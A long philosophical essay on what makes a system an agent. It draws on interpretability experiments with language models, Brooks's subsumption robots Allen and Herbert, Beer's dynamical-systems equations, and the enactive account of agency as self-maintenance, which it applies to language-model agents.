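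An internalist could count this written reasoning as part of the system, as with an agent's stored notes, but it may not guide the answer. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described adding the ones and carrying the 1. Its features suggested instead that one path estimated the total while another worked out the last digit. A high score shows that a model can produce plans that work, but not that its written reasoning produced them. To test that, experimenters would need to alter the reasoning and see whether the answer changes.

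### Learning from consequences

The experiments so far concern states inside a finished network, but we can also ask how the network acquired them. The American philosopher Fred Dretske argued that learning can give an inner state's meaning a role in explaining behaviour. In a 1999 paper, he described a bird that eats a poisonous monarch butterfly, vomits, and from then on avoids butterflies that look like it. An inner state that registers the wing pattern now makes the bird turn away. The state acquired this effect through the bird's own experience, because it registers that pattern.

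A thermostat's temperature reading, by contrast, controls the boiler because an engineer knew what it registered and wired the thermostat accordingly. For Dretske, the thermostat's behaviour reflects the engineer's purposes, while the bird's reflects what it has learned.

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, points out that Dretske's criteria count too many machines as agents. A program that learns to label photographs also learns to respond selectively to its inputs, but Butlin denies that it is an agent. He holds that agency depends on sensitivity to the instrumental value of outputs, meaning how useful they are for what comes later. Reinforcement learning provides this sensitivity, but supervised learning, in which a system learns from examples with correct answers, does not.

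Suppose that a program moves through a maze. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching an exit behind a locked door and nothing for picking up the key. Reinforcement learning adjusts the program according to its total reward over an episode:

G = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

Here r₁ is the reward after the first action and r_T is the reward after the last. An episode in which the program picks up the key and leaves scores 1, while one in which it ignores the key scores 0. Training therefore makes the program more likely to pick up the key, which brings no reward itself but lets the program leave. The program that labels photographs doesn't learn to choose actions for what they make possible later, because its answer to one photograph doesn't affect which one comes next.

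Butlin later argued that some of these systems also act for reasons, because they represent the consequences and value of their actions. Dung disagrees because he thinks acting for reasons requires beliefs, which a system can combine with different goals and revise in light of evidence.

Language models make Butlin's distinction harder to apply. During pretraining, the next word always comes from the training text, so the model's predictions never affect its next input. On Butlin's view, this stage shouldn't produce an agent. Developers usually add reinforcement learning afterwards, in which the model continues from its own earlier words. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models may face more pressure to plan when they have to do this.

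Maar and colleagues also found signs of rhyme planning, though generally weaker ones, in models that had completed only the first stage of training. One likely explanation is that human poets choose words that lead up to a rhyme, so representing the rhyme early helps a model predict those words. Training on prediction alone can apparently produce something like a plan. Stronger evidence against Butlin would be a system trained only to predict that learned to accept immediate losses for later gains in settings unlike its training text. His claim about reinforcement learning would be weaker if systems trained that way turned out to repeat rewarded movements regardless of what those movements now led to.

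### Beliefs and desires in a text file

In *AI Wellbeing* (2023), Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini defend the stronger claim that language-model agents can have beliefs and desires. Their main example is a simulated town that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built at Stanford University. In one test, the researchers gave a café owner named Isabella the intention of holding a Valentine's Day party. Over two simulated days, she invited other characters, they passed the news on, and some of them came.

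Each character's memories and plans are English sentences in a file. A program retrieves the relevant ones and gives them to the language model, which produces the character's next action. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that these characters have beliefs and desires according to the leading theories. If a belief is a stored representation with the right causal role, the file contains such representations. If it is a disposition to behave in certain ways, the characters have those dispositions. If beliefs and desires are whatever states best predict behaviour, as Dennett holds, the characters have them too, since assuming that Isabella wants to hold a party predicts much of what she does.

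The argument depends on the sentences really having those roles, which experimenters can test by changing one sentence at a time. If the file records that the party is at five o'clock and that Isabella wants guests, she should tell people to come at five. If it records instead that she wants to avoid a crowd, she should stay away at five. Finding that such changes had no effect, or that a sentence guided her only in one particular wording, would count against Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini.

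Anandi Hattiangadi denied at the Montreal symposium that language models have any such states. She considers them sophisticated statistical systems that reproduce patterns in linguistic data and, according to Facal, doubts that greater intelligence would automatically make them agents. Even if she is right about the models, the agents built on them could still have beliefs.

Her objection to relying on behaviour is sound, but the rhyme experiment doesn't rely on behaviour alone. Calling a system statistical also doesn't show what it lacks, because a network may develop many kinds of internal states in order to predict statistical patterns. In another experiment, Lindsey and colleagues asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. When they replaced its features for Texas with features for California, it answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". The model had combined intermediate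 information about the state with the question, which is part of what beliefs do.

It would count against Hattiangadi if researchers found states that did this across many tasks, changed with new evidence and worked together with lasting goals. The evidence for goals is much thinner than the evidence for information, since the "rabbit" features concern a single line of verse. (Enactive theorists would not be satisfied even then, because none of these states helps the system to maintain itself.)

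### Playing a character

Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds proposed a different description in "Role Play with Large Language Models" (2023). On their view, a chatbot built on a language model plays a character, and the beliefs and desires it expresses belong to the character. The model keeps open a range of characters that fit the conversation so far, and the range narrows as the conversation continues.

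They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A chatbot says that it has thought of an object, answers the player's questions about it, and names an object when the player gives up. If the player regenerates that last reply, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits all the earlier answers. A person who changed the object would be cheating, but the chatbot may never have chosen one.

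Researchers could test that suggestion using the method of the rhyme experiment. They could look for a feature that represents the object before the first question, then replace it and see whether the answers change. Finding such a feature would be evidence against this reading of the game, just as the "rabbit" feature is evidence against pure improvisation in the couplet. It wouldn't refute the wider view, because an actor can also prepare a line in advance. Stronger evidence against that view would be a goal that persisted whichever character the model was playing, if altering that goal also changed the model's behavior in every role.

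Shanahan and his coauthors warned that a chatbot can do harm even when it is only playing a role. If it can use email or a bank account, they wrote, its actions in character have real consequences, and someone who has lost money to it will take little comfort from learning that it was playing a role.

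## Herbert: a robot without a central plan

In the 1980s Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), began building robots on the assumption that an agent does not need a plan. One of them, Herbert, roamed the laboratory collecting drink cans. Its arm picked them up without any stored sequence of steps or description of what a can is. Embodied theorists can use Herbert as evidence that purposeful movement may depend on continuous interaction with the surroundings rather than an inner plan. By contrast, researchers who look for plans inside a language model assume that an agent should have them.

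### The banana and the photograph

Brooks (1991), in *Intelligence Without Representation*, complained that AI researchers gave their programs problems they had already mostly solved. In one of his examples, a hungry person is sitting on a chair, and a banana hangs from the ceiling just out of reach. A planning program receives this scene as a few formulas, including the facts that a person can sit or stand on a chair, and needs only a short search to find how to reach the banana. A child could find the same answer from a photograph, which also shows the colour of the chair, the shadows and everything else in the room. The program doesn't have to sort through these details, because whoever wrote the formulas has already picked out what matters. Brooks thought that this selection was the hard part, and that doing it for the programs left them little to do but search.

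He also doubted that a robot could keep a detailed model of the world accurate. Brooks explains in *Challenges for Complete Creature Architectures* that a robot that builds a model has to match new sensor readings against a record made from old ones. Both contain errors, and the robot has usually moved in between, so how they line up is also uncertain.

His alternative was to keep sensing and acting in a tight loop. Suppose a robot has to reach an electrical outlet to recharge. It could calculate the outlet's coordinates and plan a path to them, or it could drive so that the outlet stays in the camera's view and never gets smaller from one picture to the next. With the second method, the robot doesn't need to estimate where the outlet is or how wrong that estimate might be, because it looks whenever it needs information about the outlet. This is what Brooks and his students meant by using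 the world as its own model.

### Allen's three layers

A conventional robot of the time passed information from perception to a world model, then to a planner, then to the motors, and it couldn't do anything until every stage worked. Brooks's subsumption architecture instead uses layers, each of which connects sensors to motors and produces a complete behaviour, such as avoiding obstacles. Engineers get the lowest layer working first, then add others on top without rebuilding it.

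Allen, Brooks's first robot of this kind, had a ring of sonar sensors and three layers:

- **Avoid.** The robot treats every sonar echo as a force pushing it away, stronger for nearer objects. It adds up the forces, turns away from the total and drives. If something is straight ahead, it halts.
- **Wander.** About every ten seconds, this layer picks a random heading. It treats the heading as a pull, adds it to the push from the obstacles, and sends the result to the motors in place of the avoid layer's own command.
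- **Explore.** When the robot isn't moving, this layer looks for a distant open space and sends the robot towards it. The robot still swerves around obstacles on the way, so the layer tracks where it has actually gone and corrects the heading.

A higher layer can interfere with a lower one in two ways. It *suppresses* a signal by replacing it with its own, as the wander layer does with the command to turn away from obstacles. It *inhibits* a signal by blocking it without replacing it. The explore layer inhibits wandering while it looks for open space, since the robot might otherwise move and make the observation useless. If the explore layer breaks down, Allen goes back to wandering and still avoids obstacles.

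Allen's explore layer keeps a heading and steers by it, which an internalist will see as a small step towards a goal. But no other part of Allen uses that heading as a record of what the robot is trying to do.

### One can

Herbert used the same approach for a harder job. According to Jonathan Connell's full report on the robot, *A Colony Architecture for an Artificial Creature*, more than 40 separate behaviours ran on 24 small processors. Together, the behaviours found cans with a laser rangefinder, collected them with the arm and brought them home with the help of a compass. *A Behavior-Based Arm Controller* (Connell, 1988) describes the 15 behaviours that ran the arm. The hand always pointed straight down and had contact switches on the fingertips, an infrared beam between the fingers, and two more beams that crossed about two inches in front of the hand.

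To start a pickup, Herbert's base only has to stop with a can within the arm's reach. One behaviour blocks all arm movements if the base has moved recently, so the arm can move once the base has been still for a while. A typical pickup from a table then goes as follows.

| What the sensors register | Behaviour | What the arm or hand does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The hand is in its travelling position | ENGARDE | Rises almost to the top of its range and moves out |
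| Nothing in particular | DESCEND | Moves straight down |
| The fingertips touch something | BOUNCE, then SURFACE | Moves up, then forward and slightly down, so that the hand hops along the table |
| Either crossed beam detects an object | EXTEND | Moves straight forward |
| The object is where the beams cross | OVER | Moves straight up |
| The beams pass above the top of the can | EXTEND, which stays on for a moment | Moves forward, so that the can passes between the fingers |
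| The can breaks the beam between the fingers | GRAB and STOP | The fingers close while the arm holds still |
| The arm has stopped away from home | HOIST, then HOME | Lifts the can, draws it back and parks |

None of these steps signals the next one to begin. The crossed beams could in principle send the can's position to the fingers, but Connell didn't connect them. Instead, OVER and EXTEND move the hand until the can is between the fingers, where it breaks a beam and triggers them to close. Connell calls this communicating through the world. The lift works the same way. HOIST responds to the arm being still, not to a message that the hand has caught a can. The arm is still because STOP has frozen it to give the slow fingers time to close. The arm also stops when it gets stuck or reaches the end of its range, and pulling back makes sense then too. Connell had first written HOME for those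 emergencies and found that it also handled successful grabs.

Some wires do connect the behaviours. When two behaviours issue different commands, a fixed order of priority determines which command reaches the motors. In Brooks's original version, a single message took control of a wire for a set time, so a robot that finished a movement early could lose the next command. Connell's behaviours instead repeat their commands continuously, and each loses control when it stops sending them. The order of priority is the closest thing Herbert's arm has to a plan, but it is the same for every can and contains no information about cans.

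Herbert's hand closes on anything that breaks the beam, including a person's fingers. The person can shake them loose, because the jolt trips a switch in the wrist and another behaviour opens the hand. So an observer who predicts that Herbert will pick up *cans* will sometimes be wrong where someone who knows the circuits would be right. The arm would also do badly on the causal test that Kenton and colleagues tried on their mouse. If someone glued every can to its table, none of the 15 behaviours would make the hand reach for cans less often.

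Yet Herbert has plenty of the close control during movement that helps to exclude deviant causal chains, since its hand's movements depend on the can at nearly every moment. It lacks an intention for that control to serve, so an internalist will deny that it acts. An embodied theorist can reply that people often pick up a cup or turn a door handle without intending each adjustment either.

Herbert's performance is a reason for caution. The robot was very unreliable, and a decade later there was still no record of it completing a whole can-collecting trip without a mistake. By then, no other robot built purely from subsumption layers had matched Herbert.

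### Beer's two equations

The cycle of sensing and moving that links Herbert's hand to the can is called a sensorimotor loop. Beer (1995), in *A dynamical systems perspective on agent-environment interaction*, gives such loops a mathematical form. He treats the agent and its environment as two dynamical systems, meaning sets of quantities that change over time according to fixed rules. Leaving out constants, the equations are:

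dx_A/dt = A(x_A; S(x_E))

dx_E/dt = E(x_E; M(x_A))

- x_A is the state of the agent, such as the activity in its circuits.
- x_E is the state of the environment, such as where the can is relative to the hand.
- dx_A/dt and dx_E/dt are the rates at which the two states change.
- A and E are the rules that determine those changes.
- S, the sensory function, converts the environment's state into an input to the agent.
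- M, the motor function, converts the agent's state into an effect on the environment.

Each equation contains the other system's state, so nobody can work out what the agent will do from the first equation alone.

A made-up robot driving beside a wall shows what follows from this. Let e be the number of metres by which the robot is too far from the wall, and let a be the sideways speed its controller commands, with positive values taking it further away. Suppose that

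da/dt = −a − 2e

de/dt = a

The first equation describes the robot and the second describes its surroundings. If an experimenter feeds the robot a constant sensor reading, a settles smoothly at one value. If she holds a constant, the distance changes at a steady rate. Neither half swings back and forth by itself. Together, however, they give

d²e/dt² = −de/dt − 2e

which also describes a weight bobbing on a spring with friction. Starting from rest one metre too far out, the robot drives in, overshoots by about 30 centimetres, comes back and settles at the right distance.

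On ice, the same robot's wheels produce only a tenth of the sideways movement, so de/dt = 0.1a. The robot stops swinging and creeps towards the right distance without overshooting, although its controller is the same. No part of the program makes the robot swing, because the swinging depends on both the robot and the floor.

Beer also studied a less obvious case in *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception*, where a simulated agent moves left and right as shapes fall towards it. An evolutionary search had selected its small neural network for catching circles and avoiding diamonds. Beer analyses the whole coupled system first, then the interaction between agent and environment, and then the neurons. He thus studies how the network contributes to a pattern of movement, rather than starting by looking for a neuron that stands for "circle".

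The equations can't show which systems are agents, though. The earth and the moon are coupled too. And x_A could include anything, even all of Shakey's formulas and its current plan, so the equations don't count against internal representations either. Decades later Beer, in *On the Proper Treatment of Dynamics in Cognitive Science*, acknowledged that the bare idea of a dynamical system is too weak to be a theory of anything. His 1995 paper does include a standard of success, which is that the coupled system's course must satisfy a given constraint. For the wall-following robot, the constraint is an acceptable range of distances, and an engineer gives it. (Enactive theorists want the standard to come from the system's own work of maintaining itself.)

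### What Brooks said about representation

Brooks claimed that representation is "the wrong unit of abstraction in building the bulkiest parts of intelligent systems", which leaves room for it in the less bulky parts. Many readers nevertheless took his paper's title literally. Later in 1991, in a passage that the retrospective *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective* quotes, he called it invalid to criticise him for advocating no representation at all. He accepted partial models of the world, but rejected any explicit representation of goals inside the machine and the traditional scheme in which a central store of symbols matches the objects in the world one to one.

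Maja Matarić, another member of the MIT group, built a robot that made maps as it wandered through indoor spaces and changed its behaviour based on what it had encountered. Each landmark on its maps was a record that certain detectors had fired as the robot passed, rather than a wall or door as a person would describe it. These detectors averaged noisy sonar readings over time. Brooks cites the robot as one that does much more than react, without a model of objective reality.

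Since partial models are allowed, the disagreement with internalists is narrower than the slogan implies. An internalist could accept Matarić's maps as something like beliefs, but Brooks's ban on explicit goals still conflicts with internalism. Müller (2007), in *Is there a future for AI without representation?*, likewise focuses on the picture of an agent as a *central* processor of representations. He thinks that if cognitive science gives up this picture, Brooks's approach is promising for intelligent agents, though not for conscious ones.

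### Tea for several people

Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?*, asks how much of human behaviour could work the way Herbert does. He takes Brooks to say about 97%. Kirsh grants that a high proportion of insect behaviour works this way, and that a surprising amount of human behaviour does too. His best example is a jigsaw puzzle. A player can try a piece, see whether it fits and carry on, because a correct piece never spoils a later move. The puzzle and the pieces contain all the information she needs, provided she looks in the right places.

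Making tea for guests is different. Pouring and stirring may need only good perception, but someone first has to put out enough cups for people who may still be in another room. Arranging the tray requires thinking about how many things still have to go on it and how steady it must be on the way to the parlour. More generally, Kirsh argues that the present scene can guide action only if it contains enough clues and acting on them doesn't lead to a dead end. He also argues that people need concepts to predict one another, take precautions, follow advice and adapt old methods to new problems. By concepts he means the ability to pick out a property that different things share and to consider whether something else might have it, including in situations that haven't happened.

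He makes a similar point about desires. A robot built on Brooks's model, sent to fetch a midnight snack, would open the refrigerator and choose food according to its strongest current need. This works for hunger and thirst, but it fails when taste, diet and tomorrow's lunch invitation all matter at once, because they have no fixed order of priority like the one in Herbert's wiring.

Some of Kirsh's objections are weaker. He worries that a hand tuned to the look of a cola can would be useless for a coffee cup. Herbert's hand had the opposite problem, because it would close on either and couldn't tell them apart.

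The best reply to the tea example is that people often arrange the world so that they don't have to think ahead. A host who sets out one cup as each guest arrives doesn't need to count, and the row of cups then shows how much water to boil. Matarić's robot shows that a machine can also use its past to guide its present behavior without full-blown concepts. But this reply is limited, because someone has to think of setting out the cups, and the host can't learn from any arrangement of the kitchen that a guest who is still on the train doesn't drink milk. The philosopher Andy Clark later called such tasks "representation-hungry", meaning that they concern things that are distant, abstract or not real. He expected to find inner models wherever people handle these tasks well.

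Brooks also argued from evolution that reasoning must be fairly simple once seeing and moving are in place, because those abilities took billions of years to evolve, whereas writing and expert knowledge appeared within the last few thousand. Kirsh attributes this speed to language, which let people pass on what they learned through culture, and culture spreads information much faster than genes do. The short time therefore doesn't show that reasoning is a minor addition to Herbert-like skills. Kirsh seems right that such skills need managing, though Brooks also seems right that whatever manages them can leave most of the details to them.

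### A robot made of software

Etzioni (1993), in *Intelligence without Robots*, accepted that researchers should study complete agents in real environments but denied that the agents had to be robots. He and his colleagues at the University of Washington were building a "softbot", a program that worked in the Unix operating system. Experiments on it were cheap and easy to repeat, and required no hardware repairs. The work was still not trivial, because the softbot had to plan with incomplete information about the system and mix planning with action.

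Brooks's usual complaint about work in simulated worlds was that it hides the problem of uncertainty. In a simulation, a short string of bits can describe the world completely, and a program can read it without error. This objection doesn't fully answer Etzioni's point, because an operating system isn't a simulation. When a softbot deletes a file, the file is gone, and other users can change the system while the softbot is working.

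The banana example supports a stronger reply. Programmers have already given everything in an operating system a name, a type and a size, so the softbot gets the formulas and not the photograph. Etzioni could answer that no researcher has simplified this environment for the experiment, and that files are the objects such an agent has to deal with. That is a good reason to study softbots, but a weaker reason to think that research on them will explain how an animal or a robot copes with a cluttered room.

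The exchange also bears on language-model agents, since most of them work in the kind of environment Etzioni recommended. An agent that runs a command, reads the error message and tries another command is in a loop in which its actions change what it reads next. But the loop runs in separate turns, and the files mostly stay the same while the model computes. An embodied theorist who requires a body and *continuous* sensing will say that the agent resembles Herbert only in having such a loop.

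### Planners above, reflexes below

Brooks wrote in 1990 that the traditional approach and his own seemed somewhat complementary, and that it was worth asking whether a combination would be more powerful. Shakey had already combined them to some extent, since its planner arranged the steps and tight feedback loops carried them out.

During the 1990s roboticists made the combination explicit, often in three layers. The bottom layer links sensors to motors with little or no memory, as Allen did to avoid obstacles. The middle layer runs familiar routines, such as going through a doorway, and tracks the progress of each. The top layer searches for a plan, which is slow. A can-collecting robot of this type could plan which offices to visit and in what order, and leave the grasping to something like GRAB. If a person stepped in front of it, the bottom layer would stop the wheels at once, even if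 the planner needed another minute to find a new route.

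## A bacterium in a sugar gradient: agency as self-maintenance

Enactive theorists' standard example of a simple agent is a bacterium, such as the gut microbe *Escherichia coli*, swimming towards food. A bacterium that keeps missing its food dies, whereas Herbert's circuits would be unchanged even if it missed every can. Enactive theorists think this difference matters more to agency than how smoothly either of them moves.

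### Runs and tumbles

*E. coli* is about two thousandths of a millimetre long and swims by rotating several filaments. When the motors at their bases all turn counterclockwise, the filaments form a bundle and push the cell forward in a fairly straight line. Such a run lasts about a second on average. When some of the motors turn clockwise, the bundle comes apart and the cell tumbles on the spot for about a tenth of a second, then sets off in a new, largely random direction.

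The cell can't steer towards sugar, but it is less likely to tumble while the sugar concentration around it is rising. Runs up the gradient therefore last longer than runs down it, and the cell drifts towards the sugar.

To do this, it compares concentrations over time instead of between its two ends. In 1972 Robert Macnab and Daniel Koshland showed this in *Salmonella*, a related bacterium, by suddenly mixing the cells into a stronger solution of an attractant. The new solution was the same everywhere, yet for a while the cells swam smoothly, as if climbing a gradient. Later experiments showed that *E. coli* compares the concentration over roughly the last second with that over the three seconds before it. Its receptors respond to sugar almost at once, but enzymes take several seconds to adjust them to the new level by adding or removing small chemical groups. The number of these groups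 therefore lags behind the present concentration and serves as a chemical memory of the recent past.

### Individuality

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009), compared definitions of agency from robotics, computer science and biology, including Russell and Norvig's. They found that the definitions share the idea of a system doing something by itself, according to some goal or norm, in an environment. From this they argued that a system is an agent if and only if it meets three conditions: individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity.

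Individuality requires a system to produce and maintain the boundary between itself and its surroundings. An observer can draw a boundary around almost anything, such as the desk, lamp and pen that make up a workplace. The parts of a clock hold together mechanically, but which parts belong to it *as a clock* depends on what people use it for. Barandiaran and colleagues make much the same point about robots. *E. coli*, by contrast, makes its own membrane through its metabolism, and the membrane keeps the metabolic chemicals together.

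They also argue that without individuality there would be an infinite regress. If an observer has to draw the agent's boundary, the observer must also be an individual, so a second observer would have to draw the first one's boundary, and so on. This argument shows at most that *some* individuals must define themselves. The regress would stop with a person who draws a boundary around a robot, so the argument doesn't rule out the robot as an agent.

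### Normativity

The normativity condition is that things can go well or badly for the system by a standard its own activity sets. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, illustrates how this could begin with a protocell, a simple precursor of a living cell. It runs on three reactions:

A → B + W

B → C + M

C + F → 2A

F is food that enters from outside, W is waste, and the M molecules assemble into a membrane. Adding the reactions together gives

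A + F → 2A + M + W

so each round produces more of the starting chemical as well as material for the membrane around it. If B produces M too slowly, the membrane decays faster than the reactions can replace it, and the whole network falls apart. There is therefore a rate at which B has to work, and no designer or observer chose it. A planet can't fail to obey the law of gravity, but a protocell can fail to keep its membrane intact.

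A tornado also keeps its own pattern going for a while and affects its surroundings, but Barandiaran points out that it can do nothing to survive when the weather changes. Ezequiel Di Paolo introduced the notion of adaptivity to mark this kind of difference. Tomczyk (2024) explains in *I Act Therefore I Live?* that Di Paolo regards bare self-production as all or nothing. A cell that only produced itself would count as doing equally well in plentiful and dwindling food until it fell apart. An adaptive cell can tell better conditions from worse ones and improve its situation before it is too late. This capacity comes in degrees, and the tumbling of *E. coli* is a modest example. A small drop in sugar won't kill the cell, but it makes the cell more likely to change direction.

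The link between what the cell does and what it needs is looser than this suggests. In 1969 the biochemist Julius Adler reported that mutants of *E. coli* that could not use the sugar galactose still swam towards it. Their receptors registered the sugar, not whether it fed them. An enactivist could call this a mistake by the cell's own standard, since normativity requires that failure be possible. But evolution matched the receptors to the cell's needs, and a critic might compare it to the engineer who wires a thermostat. The best reply is that the receptors last only as long as the metabolism keeps building them, whereas a thermostat's sensor doesn't depend on whether the room gets warm. *E. coli* also has a receptor that responds to changes in its own energy supply, which is closer to what the enactive account needs. (Barandiaran and colleagues specify chemotaxis that depends on metabolism,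 chemotaxis being movement guided by chemicals.)

Barrett, in *The Normative Turn in Enactive Theory*, traces these ideas from the philosopher Hans Jonas through a 2002 paper by Andreas Weber and Francisco Varela to the work of Di Paolo and his colleagues. Barrett finds their definitions of value and normativity problematically ambiguous. The ambiguity matters for the galactose mutants, because "good for the cell" could mean either what keeps it alive or what its receptors steer it toward.

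### Interactional asymmetry

Interactional asymmetry requires that the system itself regulate its exchange with the environment. Barandiaran and colleagues reject two simpler definitions. The first says that the agent is whatever supplies the energy for a movement, which would exclude a gliding bird because the wind supplies most of the energy. The second says that the agent is whatever changes first, in a way that statistics could detect. This doesn't reliably separate action from accident, because a person diving into the sea moves much like a person who has fallen, apart from a split second at the edge of the cliff.

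They propose instead that an agent changes the conditions of the interaction:

dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p is part of Q

- S is the state of the system and E is the state of its environment.
- F and G are the rules by which the two states change.
- Q is the set of conditions under which they affect each other.
- p stands for those conditions that the system can alter, and Δp for the alteration.
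- H is the rule by which the system's state alters p, and T is the period in which this happens.

The equations for S and E resemble Beer's and treat system and environment alike. The equation for p applies only to the system, and only during T. The diver's muscles change p by moving her off the rock and into the air, where gravity makes her fall. For *E. coli*, p would include how often the cell tumbles. The cell can't move the sugar, but it can change how long it travels in one direction by tumbling more or less often.

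Barandiaran and colleagues apply the conditions to five cases. A Parkinson's tremor fails only the normativity condition, and a kitten whose mother warms it fails only the interactional asymmetry condition. Nothing could fail the individuality condition alone, because they treat it as a precondition for the other two.

| Case | Individuality | Interactional asymmetry | Normativity | Agent? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
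| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| A cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the cell benefits | No |
| A person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A kitten whose mother warms it | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| A bacterium whose metabolism guides it up a gradient | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Tomczyk reports an objection from Fred Cummins that an observer could treat the cat and the kitten as a single system. The movement that brings them together then comes from inside the system, and all three conditions seem to hold. So the observer appears to choose the boundary, just as with a neural network. An enactivist can reply that the observer only chooses which self-maintaining system to study. The cat and the kitten each maintain a body whether or not anyone is watching, and it would take further evidence to show that the pair maintains itself as a unit.

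Tomczyk applies the conditions more loosely, arguing that a person and a smartphone or computer program can together form an autonomous agent if they are closely coupled, with the person supplying the self-maintenance. This makes the conditions too easy to meet. If a person's metabolism can count as self-maintenance for a system that includes whatever she is using, a householder and her thermostat might also qualify.

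### A thermostat and a program in a maze

On its own, a thermostat fails the individuality condition because a factory made its case and the thermostat does nothing to repair it if it cracks. It also fails the normativity condition. A room at 5° is a failure for the householder, but the thermostat would last just as well with its set point at 5° as at 20°. It comes closest to meeting the interactional asymmetry condition, because closing its switch changes how heat flows into the room. But Barandiaran and colleagues would not count this as the thermostat's own regulation, because it isn't an individual in their sense.

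A reinforcement-learning program does slightly better. For example, a program may learn to pick up a key because the key lets it reach a rewarded exit. Its past actions change it, and its choices affect what happens to it next. At the Montreal symposium, Clémence Bergerot tested such programs against much the same three conditions and found a rudimentary version of each. But a score of zero is a failure by the designers' standard, and nothing in the program breaks down because of it.

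Bergerot also discussed a measure called empowerment, which according to Facal concerns how much control a system has over its environment. The usual definition is

empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S′)

where A is the program's action, S′ is what it senses afterwards, p(a) is how often it chooses each action, and I is how much information the action carries about the result. If moves have certain results and the program can see where it is, this is just the logarithm of the number of places it can reach. At a crossing from which its next move can take it to any of four squares, the program has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of empowerment. If every move leaves it where it is, it has log₂ 1 = 0.

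A program that seeks empowerment over many moves has a reason to pick up the key even if nobody rewards it for leaving the maze. This strengthens the case that the program has interactional asymmetry. But as Bergerot noted, this approach replaces goals with control. Having more squares to choose from isn't good for the program in the way that sugar is good for a cell.

### What Barandiaran and Almendros conclude about language models

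Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, apply the three conditions to language models such as those behind ChatGPT. In their view, these models lack individuality and normativity and only partly meet the condition of interactional asymmetry. (The paper came out in a journal in 2025.)

A language model does not produce or repair itself, because engineers train it and other people keep the servers running. Conversations don't change the trained network either. Barandiaran and Almendros add that it is hard even to say what the individual would be. No part of the system marks itself off from the rest. The text passes through as a grid of numbers, the network is a fixed set of operations on that grid, and the chips could run other software equally well.

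As for normativity, a language model that gives wrong answers is in no danger of falling apart. Training adjusts it to reduce an error, but people choose how to measure that error. Barandiaran and Almendros also say that models can often find their own mistakes when asked but never notice them otherwise. This evidence is weaker now, since models that write out their reasoning often reject a step halfway through and try another.

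The rest of the argument doesn't depend on that evidence. Barandiaran and Almendros call the output of these models "purpose-structured" because the models learned from text that people wrote for a purpose. They also call it "purpose-bounded" because further training keeps it within limits that people find sensible. They apply the same description to models that reason in writing. So better self-correction wouldn't change their minds unless the model also had something at stake. An internalist would care much more about whether a state inside the model guides the correction.

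Language models partly meet the condition of interactional asymmetry. A model only reacts to its input, but each token it produces becomes part of the next input. Barandiaran and Almendros compare this to a system that rolls downhill and can, in the right setting, reshape the landscape as it goes.

### Memory, tools and planning loops

They then consider five additions engineers use to turn language models into agents: longer memory, planning, evaluation of earlier output, tools, and several models working together. They compare the bare model to Leonard Shelby, the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories. He regains some control over his life by leaving himself notes and photographs to consult later, much as a language-model agent saves notes and reads them back.

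The additions strengthen interactional asymmetry: an agent with a browser, for example, chooses which page to open and so determines what it reads next. Barandiaran and Almendros still deny that it is a genuine agent, because none of the five additions gives it a boundary it maintains or a standard of its own.

Memory seems to matter more than they allow. They deny that a language model has individuality partly because its own activity doesn't directly affect it. But an agent that writes a note on Monday and acts on it on Tuesday is affected by its own activity, even though the network's weights don't change. Their other reason still applies, because the notes don't build or repair anything the agent runs on.

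Barandiaran and Almendros also doubted that such agents would be reliable, because small errors add up when nobody corrects them. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time and never corrects itself will complete a 35-step job correctly only about half the time. Agents have since become much better at long tasks, but this doesn't affect the verdict, because they treated performance as an open empirical question, separate from whether the system meets the three conditions.

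### A library that talks

To describe what language models do if they aren't agents, Barandiaran and Almendros distinguish an action, which the agent defines by its own purpose, from an operation, which someone else defines by its result. They use "task" for anything that can be either. Translating a letter, for example, is an action when a person does it and an operation when a machine does.

They call a chatbot an "interlocutor automaton". It is an automaton because it can carry out long operations without help but doesn't set its own norms. It is an interlocutor because it can hold a conversation and because it mediates between its users and a vast amount of human writing, which is why they also call it a library that talks. They think the conversation can be real for the human, who responds as if somebody were on the other side.

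Barandiaran and Almendros also argue that these systems can change how people act. When a program suggests the rest of a sentence, a writer may accept words she hadn't yet thought of and regard them as her own. They call this "midtended" agency because the intention forms partly in the writer and partly in her exchange with the program. The writer is still the only agent, though she comes up with less of the sentence herself.

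### Agency without intelligence, or intelligence without agency?

The philosopher Luciano Floridi describes language models as agency without intelligence. According to Barandiaran and Almendros, he holds that everything that exists is informational, and that an agent is something that can perform actions without outside direction or control. On that view, a language model could be an agent without understanding anything. Barandiaran and Almendros instead call language models a collective intelligence without agency. In their view, the intelligence belongs to the people who wrote the training text, and the model makes it available to others.

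Much of this disagreement is about words. Floridi uses "agency" for getting things done independently, while Barandiaran and Almendros use "intelligence" for doing tasks that people need intelligence to do. Both sides agree that a chatbot can write a good letter without being anything like a person. They disagree about whether a system needs a stake in the outcome to act, and the enactive view is that it does.

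Barandiaran and Almendros also object that Floridi's phrase misplaces human responsibility. This objection is weak, because calling something an agent needn't excuse the people in charge of it. A dog acts when it bites someone, but its owner may still be liable. Their stronger objection is that Floridi's definition is too broad. It assumes that a system's independent outputs are actions, but it should explain what makes an output an action.

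### Does it define life instead?

The enactive account separates an organism's actions from other things that happen to it. The kitten and the person with the tremor in the table above are alive, but being warmed and trembling aren't things they do. This distinction partly answers an objection one might raise because every successful example so far has been alive, namely that the account only explains what it is to be a living thing and calls that agency.

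This leaves open whether agents *must* be alive. A hunger striker seems to act as deliberately as anyone, yet she acts against her metabolic needs. If norms came only from metabolism, her refusal to eat would look like a malfunction.

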